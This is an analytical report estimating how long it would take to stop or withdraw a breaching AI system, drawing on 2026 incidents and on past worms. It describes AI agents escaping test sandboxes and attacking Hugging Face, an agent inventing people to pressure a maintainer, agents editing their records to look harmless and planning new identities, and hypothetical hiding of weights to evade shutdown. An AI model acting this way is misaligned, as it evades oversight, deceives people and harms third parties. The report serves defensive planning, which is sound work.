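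Claude was already part of military work. It was the first AI model approved for classified networks, according to Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026). It also ran inside Maven, Palantir's system for sorting and analysing intelligence. Within a week of the order, *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) relayed reports that the military was using Claude in its operations against Iran. In mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief expected to need more than a month just to start the transition, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

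The six months ran out at the end of August. By then the Pentagon had set a department-wide deadline of 29 September, which Breaking Defense (2026) found in a memo to contractors. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the transition was about 90% complete and Maven had switched "months ago". On 5 October, *Pentágono corta com a Anthropic* (Ferreira, 2026) relayed a BBC report that the Pentagon had completely stopped using Claude. That was 220 days after the order and more than five weeks after the original six-month deadline.

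Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* estimates that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but that retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) attributes the missed deadline to the number of systems that contained Claude. Michael, who was defending the decision, told reporters that users preferred the replacements. Michael also called it a mistake to have relied on a single model.

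The seven months are a poor estimate of how long an emergency stop would take, because the Pentagon could keep using Claude while it prepared the alternatives. They are a better guide to how long customers might struggle after a sudden withdrawal, although customers would presumably prepare alternatives faster in an emergency.

Hospitals and banks don't seem to have published similar timings. They would also have to test a replacement before trusting it, which could take weeks. Anthropic has announced that the technology company DXC will build Claude into systems that banks and airlines rely on, so this dependence is likely to grow.

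Providers give customers advance notice when there is no emergency. On 31 July 2026, GitHub announced that it would remove six models from Copilot on 1 September, and it named a replacement for each. It let individual subscribers with annual plans keep one of the six.

A model is easiest to stop before anyone depends on it. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports, so no customer had to replace it.

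### Weighing a sudden withdrawal against a delay

Giving customers notice reduces the harm from a withdrawal, but the model may do more damage in the meantime. Suppose the model is expected to do harm *h* per hour, an immediate withdrawal would cost customers *W*₀, and *t* hours' notice would reduce that cost to *W*ₜ. Waiting is worthwhile only if:

*h* · *t* < *W*₀ − *W*ₜ

If an immediate withdrawal would cost $50 million and a week's notice would reduce this to $10 million, waiting makes sense if the model will do less than $40 million of harm that week, or about $238,000 an hour. The harm from a model that is slightly too flattering to programmers might be below that rate, but the harm from one that is breaking into hospital computer systems would almost certainly be above it.

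The formula assumes that the harm is steady and that a later withdrawal would still work. Neither assumption is safe if the system might copy its weights to outside machines during the week. Even a small chance of that could justify withdrawing the model at once, because the developer could not undo the copying.

People may also disagree about *h*, as they did over Fable 5. Officials thought the jailbreak unlocked dangerous hacking abilities, and ordered the withdrawal only a day after hearing about it. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed only minor flaws, and later found that much weaker models could identify the same ones. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its tests included competitors' models, which others could check. If Anthropic was right, the withdrawal prevented little harm. It also left the organisations using Mythos 5 without a tool for finding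 flaws in their own software for at least two weeks.

Developers have their own reason to delay withdrawing a model, because less careful competitors may overtake them, as *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) points out. The paper recommends that developers write the right to restrict a model into their contracts and agree on a fallback with customers in advance. A hospital that had already tested an older model could switch to it in an emergency, which would make withdrawing the newer one less harmful and the decision to do so easier.

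### Restricting a model without withdrawing it

Measures that stop short of a shutdown partly avoid this choice. O'Brien and colleagues list four: blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing some of its abilities, and forbidding high-stakes uses.

A developer can quickly block a customer it has identified, but a malicious customer may return under another name. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm's access to Mythos when the government asked.

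A limit on requests gives staff more time to examine what an agent does. If an agent normally takes 200 steps an hour and the developer allows it 20, staff have ten times as long for each step. But the limit won't stop an agent that needs only one more step to steal a password.

Disabling tools is often the most useful measure against a breaching agent, because without them the model can only answer questions. This would stop products built on agents from working but have little effect on people who only chat with the model. However, the developer can disable only the tools it runs itself. If a customer's software carries out the model's instructions, either the customer has to disable those tools or the developer has to cut off that customer's access to the model.

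Developers can use filters to block a narrower problem. To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported jailbreak technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before, and Fable now passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The filter was ready within 18 days of the order, whereas OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt in one night. A developer may therefore need a cruder restriction while it builds a precise one.

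O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that discovers people using its agents to destabilise a small country. The company limits requests from everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services. This is a sensible response to misuse, because the emergency services are not misusing the model. It would be riskier if the model itself were at fault, since the exempt customers would be the most exposed to it, and moving them to an older model would be safer.

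### When someone else has the weights

All these restrictions depend on the developer controlling access. O'Brien and colleagues call them "largely unenforceable" for models whose weights the developer has published. When people run their own copies, as Hugging Face did when it investigated the July break-in, the developer cannot cut off their access.

The developer can delete its own copy of the model and ask others to delete theirs, but a few people can keep it available by reposting it. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded the model and each has a one in 1,000 chance of reposting it. If they act independently, the chance that nobody reposts it is 0.999^10,000, or less than one in 20,000.

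Hosting sites can still remove the model's files and any copies they recognise, which stops new downloads from those sites. Cloud providers can stop offering the model as a ready-made service and, if their terms allow it, suspend customers who run it on rented machines. But they have to know what a customer is running, and they may not be allowed to check. These measures would work best for the largest models, because few people own enough chips to run one at home. They would not affect a company or government with its own data centre, and some copies of the model would probably remain in use for years, as old copies of Log4j have.

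If the weights were stolen, rather than published by the developer under a licence that allows copying, the thief may at first have the only outside copy, so finding one group of machines could be enough. Hosting sites and cloud providers would also have a much clearer reason to remove the files, and police could seek to seize the machines.

Unlike many people who download published weights, someone who steals them will hide, so the developer may not know who has the weights or even that they were taken. Closing the developer's own service would not affect the stolen copy, and might deprive defenders of a model they could use against it. If the thief publishes the files, they become as hard to recall as weights the developer released itself. A developer that discovers a theft should therefore alert police and cloud providers at once, while there may still be only one copy to find.

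## Estimating the total time to stop a breaching AI system

CrowdStrike noticed and withdrew its faulty update in 78 minutes, while attackers were still exploiting Log4Shell almost five years after it became public. Much of the difference comes from how many parties had to act before the harm stopped.

| Crisis | Time to notice | Time to stop | Time to finish | Who controlled the remedy | Who had to act to stop it |
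|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | 5 hours | 44 hours | At least a month | Each site's administrators | Every infected site |
| Conficker, 2008 | 1 to 2 days | 82 days for variants A and B | More than 10 years | Domain name registries | More than 100 organisations |
| WannaCry, 2017 | 6 hours | 1.5 hours | More than 2 years | Whoever registered the domain | One person |
| Log4Shell, 2021 | Hours after disclosure | Not yet stopped | Not yet finished | Apache, then suppliers and owners | Every owner |
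| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Part of the 78 minutes | Rest of the 78 minutes | 11 days | CrowdStrike | One company |
| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | 11.5 days | 5.6 hours to the first stop | 10 days after the alert | OpenAI | One company |

A party that could end the harm alone at least began to do so within six hours of noticing it, but stopping the harm took 44 hours or much longer when many parties had to act. The Morris worm was stopped quickly for a crisis that needed many parties to act, probably because the internet was small and the worm made machines unusable, which gave administrators a strong reason to respond.

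The time to notice a breach depends more on how visible the harm is than on whether someone can switch the system off centrally. OpenAI could switch off its agents without anyone's help, yet they ran for almost twelve days before they were first stopped. The Morris worm was gone from most sites in about two days, even though nobody could switch it off centrally.

How long it takes to finish a repair depends largely on whether owners can put it off. CrowdStrike's customers had millions of machines to fix, but most finished within days because the machines would not start. Computers with Conficker or an old copy of Log4j kept working, so their owners could ignore the problem for years.

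Six crises are too few to prove any of this, and WannaCry was stopped quickly only because its code happened to contain a check that could be used to halt it. But the figures allow rough estimates for AI systems in three situations. The low figures assume that everything goes well. The high figures come from real cases that went slowly, and stopping an AI system could take longer than that.

### A system that runs only inside its developer

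The closest precedent is OpenAI's incident in July 2026. The alert came about 11.5 days after the agents regained internet access, and staff began stopping them 5.6 hours later. Detection took 98% of the time before staff began stopping the agents. Staff shut down the last known copy ten days after the alert, about 21.5 days after the agents regained access.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident that month and stopped it faster. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge in which seven models were deliberately given internet access. In ten of the runs, agents took action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept the code.

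This behaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, a monitoring tool flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. It therefore took about three days to notice the behaviour and less than an hour after that to stop it.

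AISI had some advantages over OpenAI. Its alert came on a Tuesday morning rather than before dawn on a Sunday, and it had to deal with 122 runs rather than tens of thousands of agents. Staff also quickly found the malicious code on a public website, and this was hard to mistake for normal test behaviour. But the alert was partly luck. It came from general security monitoring, which the agent triggered by using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. The agent might have continued for longer if it had used an ordinary connection.

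| Stage | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 30 minutes: OpenAI's notification goal | 11.5 days: OpenAI in July |
| Begin the stop | 30 minutes: OpenAI's decision rule | 5.6 hours: OpenAI in July |
| Shut down the last copy | 30 minutes: based on Google's "red button" in 2025 | 10 days from the alert: OpenAI in July |
| **Total (estimate)** | **1.5 hours** | **21.5 days** |

The 10 days include the 5.6 hours, so the high total counts them once. In the high estimate, noticing the breach takes longest, and finding the last copy takes almost as long. In the low estimate, no single stage takes up most of the time, but the half-hour for finding the last copy is realistic only if the developer already has a complete list of copies. The high total could be far higher, because some of Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for months.

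OpenAI's new rules could greatly shorten the response. If a monitor had flagged the agents as soon as they reached the internet on 8 July, staff would have received the notification within 30 minutes and paused the tests within another 30, more than three days before the agents stole anything from Hugging Face.

However, OpenAI's notification goal counts from when a monitor surfaces the activity, not from when the activity starts. The gain therefore depends almost entirely on detection:

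| When a monitor flags the agents | Time from internet access to the pause |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 1 hour |
| A day before the break-in, as OpenAI says its current monitors would have done | 53 hours at most |
| On 19 July, as happened | 11.5 days plus 1 hour |

With no improvement in detection, the two half-hour limits would have saved four and a half hours out of almost twelve days.

Real monitors will catch some breaches and miss others. Suppose they flag a share *q* of breaches immediately, and the rest come to light only after 11.5 days. The average time to a pause, in hours, is then:

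*q* · 1 + (1 − *q*) · 277

If the monitors catch half of the breaches, the average time to stop the system is 139 hours, or nearly six days. A rate of half may be realistic, since half of the simulated attacks in Anthropic's published test got past its monitors every time, though its current monitors may be better. Monitors would have to catch about 92% of breaches immediately to bring the average below one day.

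### A system that serves customers through several cloud providers

Arranging a stop takes longer when customers depend on the system and other companies also run it. The harm may also happen in customers' networks, where the developer can't see it. Mandiant's 14-day median for ordinary intrusions in 2025 is therefore a better guide to the high estimate of the time to notice than OpenAI's 11.5 days.

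| Stage | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 30 minutes: OpenAI's notification goal | 14 days: Mandiant's median for 2025 |
| Decide | 30 minutes: OpenAI's decision rule, if it also covered products | 5 days: DigiCert's delay in 2024 |
| Close the model everywhere | 4.7 hours: Fable 5 in June 2026 | 24 hours: the GPT-4o rollback in 2025 |
| Shut down the last copy | 30 minutes: based on Google's "red button" | 10 days: OpenAI in July |
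| **Total (estimate)** | **About 6 hours** | **About 30 days** |

Closing the model accounts for three quarters of the low estimate. That time comes from Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5, when the government had already made the decision and everyone knew which model to stop. A developer that had prepared a single switch with its cloud providers could probably close a model faster.

In the high estimate, noticing takes almost half of the total time. The five days for a decision are probably too many for an attack in progress, because DigiCert considered its error nearly harmless. The ten days for the last copy may be too few, because OpenAI was searching only its own systems, while this developer would also have to rely on searches by several other companies.

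Exemptions for important customers could add far more time. The Pentagon took 220 days to stop using Claude after President Trump's order. If a customer received a similar exemption from an emergency stop, the high total would rise to about eight months, and replacing the model would become by far the longest stage.

Programs the agents have started and access tokens they hold may keep working after the model is shut down. Staff can stop the programs and revoke the tokens while the providers are shutting down the model, so this work would add to the total time only if it took longer than the other stages.

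### Copies on machines the developer does not control

Once copies of the system are on other people's machines, the developer has to find them and get someone else to act. Barnett and colleagues describe an optimistic scenario in which the system has reached only a few data centres that are easy to locate. If it has spread to many personal computers, they think it is unclear whether shutting it down is technically possible.

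| Stage | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 6 hours: WannaCry | 122 days: Mandiant's median for espionage in 2025 |
| Find whoever controls the machines and get them to act | 7 days: tracing the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI | 82 days: Conficker A and B |
| Shut down the last copy | 10 days: OpenAI in July | More than 10 years: Conficker |
| **Total (estimate)** | **About 17 days** | **More than 10 years** |

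Shutting down the last copy is the longest stage in both estimates. The low total assumes that the harm is as obvious as WannaCry's and that the owner of the machines cooperates immediately. The seven-day figure is also optimistic for stolen weights, because a thief would not come forward voluntarily as OpenAI did.

The number of copies matters less than how quickly people remove them. If removal has a half-life of *h*, the time until only one of *N* copies is left is:

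*h* · log₂ *N*

Removing 1,000 copies would take about ten half-lives. If owners acted as quickly as Wiz's customers did at first during Log4Shell, with a half-life of 12 days, that would be about four months. At Conficker's half-life of two and a half years, it would be 25 years. Starting with 100 copies would shorten either figure by only a third. Removal would take longer if it slowed over time, as patching does.

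The formula also applies only if no new copies appear. If the system can copy itself, defenders must remove copies faster than it creates them, or they will never finish.

### Whether past crises are a fair guide

There don't seem to be any published estimates of the total time it would take to stop a breaching AI system, but METR has judged whether a company could do it. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined "rogue deployments", which are groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust. A later METR progress report (2026) stated more concretely that the agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept it going against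 a high-priority effort to shut it down.

This supports the view that worms are too pessimistic a comparison. No single organization controlled the machines that the Morris worm or Conficker infected, whereas a developer usually controls the computers its model runs on, holds the weights and issues many of the credentials. Responders can also use AI, which greatly sped up Hugging Face's investigation in July.

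METR's conclusion is only partly reassuring. An active investigation begins only after someone notices a problem, and noticing was the slow part at OpenAI in July. The assessment also ended in mid-March, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months. The four companies could remove confidential information from the report or withdraw without anyone knowing. METR says it stands by its findings despite these limits, but a company with worse results could easily have withdrawn.

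The pessimists mainly argue that a capable AI system, unlike a worm, can change its plans. After OpenAI rebuilt its damaged software store in July, the agents found another way onto the internet within a day of the tests restarting. During the AISI incident, a member of the public challenged an agent's malicious code, and the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. Some of AISI's agents then found and used accounts and instructions that another agent had left behind, so ending one run did not remove everything it had set up.

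Gruetzemacher imagines a system that goes further and hides pieces of its weights on many people's devices. A small program monitors the news and restarts the system when responders begin to relax. Gruetzemacher concedes that this would be slow and would need a great deal of computing power. No known system has done this. But Gruetzemacher is right to warn more generally that responders who lift their restrictions before removing the threat will have to start again. OpenAI experienced a mild version of this when it restarted its tests on 7 July.

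A system can also do more harm while people decide what to do. Wijk and colleagues found that just over 50 of OpenAI's agents had joined the main message board within a few hours of its first message on 8 July. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 were taking part in the attack on Hugging Face. Part of this growth came from further batches of agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July. A pause on the first evening would have prevented those launches and left staff with far fewer agents to investigate. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a single run scanned about 9,000 targets before it found one to attack.

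Somani and colleagues add that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. Some evidence suggests that detection is the weak point. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes two 2025 exercises about a loss of control at an AI company, which showed that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that they still lag after the changes companies made this summer. The same institute published both pieces, so they are not independent, but the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI support the same conclusion.

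Past crises are probably a good guide to how long people take to gather, work out what is happening and decide what to do. Stopping a system inside one company takes less time than those crises would imply, as the hour AISI took suggests. But noticing the problem takes longer. People noticed the Morris worm and WannaCry within hours, while the AI incidents of 2026 went unnoticed for days at AISI and OpenAI and for months at Anthropic.

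For copies outside the developer's control, the comparison with Conficker could overestimate or underestimate the time needed to stop them. A large model needs specialised chips, so it can't hide on millions of home computers as easily as Conficker did. However, Conficker could not write itself a new way of spreading, and its author lost interest after a few months. Defenders can't assume that either would be true of an AI system trying to survive.

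### Which preparations would save the most time

The savings below are estimates based on the cases above, and they overlap, so they cannot simply be added together.

| Rank | Preparation | Time it could save | Main evidence | Cost of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Block outgoing traffic by default | Years, if it keeps a copy from escaping | Conficker and Log4j | Legitimate transfers wait for approval |
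| 2 | Monitor everything agents do, including in tests | About 9 days | OpenAI's claim about its current monitors | Many alerts for staff to check |
| 3 | Keep a list of every copy of a model | Up to 10 days | OpenAI's search in July | Almost none |
| 4 | Agree on emergency withdrawals with customers and providers | Up to 5 days | DigiCert's delay, compared with Fable 5 | A mistaken withdrawal interrupts essential services |
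| 5 | Pause tests unless staff can rule out a real problem | About 4.5 hours | OpenAI and AISI in July | Some tests lose hours or days |
| 6 | Block dangerous actions automatically | Up to an hour | Anthropic's new system, so far without published timings | Each mistake interrupts a legitimate task |

Monitoring ranks above the list of copies because it shortens the time the system spends doing harm, even though the list might save a day more. Most of OpenAI's ten-day search took place after the known attacks had ended. The list is still well worth having because it produces hardly any false alarms and developers can start on it before solving any of the harder problems of detection.

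Blocking outgoing traffic comes first because it helps keep an incident inside the company, where people can end it in hours or days. By the end of August 2026, Anthropic had set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. This doesn't guarantee containment, since OpenAI's test agents had no direct internet access in July and still got out through a permitted service.

People can easily underestimate how much staff time better monitoring requires. If monitors raise 100 false alarms a day and each takes half an hour to rule out, that is 50 hours of work a day, enough to occupy at least six people full-time. If there is one real breach a month, staff will have to find it among about 3,000 false alarms.

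People who see that many false alarms may start to dismiss real ones. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed automated warnings about flawed training tasks, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. A developer could also reserve urgent alerts for a few unmistakable signs, such as an internet connection from a test that should not have one, and leave weaker signals for review during working hours.

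A broad pause can disrupt far more work than pausing a single test. After its incidents, Anthropic stopped its riskier training tasks on unreleased models for several weeks, and some were still off at the end of August. Staff who expect every pause to last that long will hesitate to order one. Developers can reduce the disruption by deciding in advance what staff have to check before they restart a test.

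Automatic blocking saves the least time, but even an hour's delay can matter. A large model's weights could be copied out over a fast connection within minutes, so even a team that met both of OpenAI's half-hour limits would be too late to stop the transfer.

Anthropic's new system checks for attempts to escape a test environment or for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI has a similar tool for its coding agents that uses another model to review risky actions first. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this tool would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the July transcripts it tested. Those results are encouraging, but OpenAI already knew that the transcripts contained an attack, and it has not said how often the tool would interrupt harmless work.

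Gruetzemacher recommends that an automatic stop should disconnect the system if the stop itself breaks. This would protect against an agent that disables its monitor, but it would also interrupt the system whenever the monitor fails for an ordinary reason. The protection is worth those interruptions in an internal test. If hospitals use the model, the developer should first make sure that the hospitals have something else to switch to.
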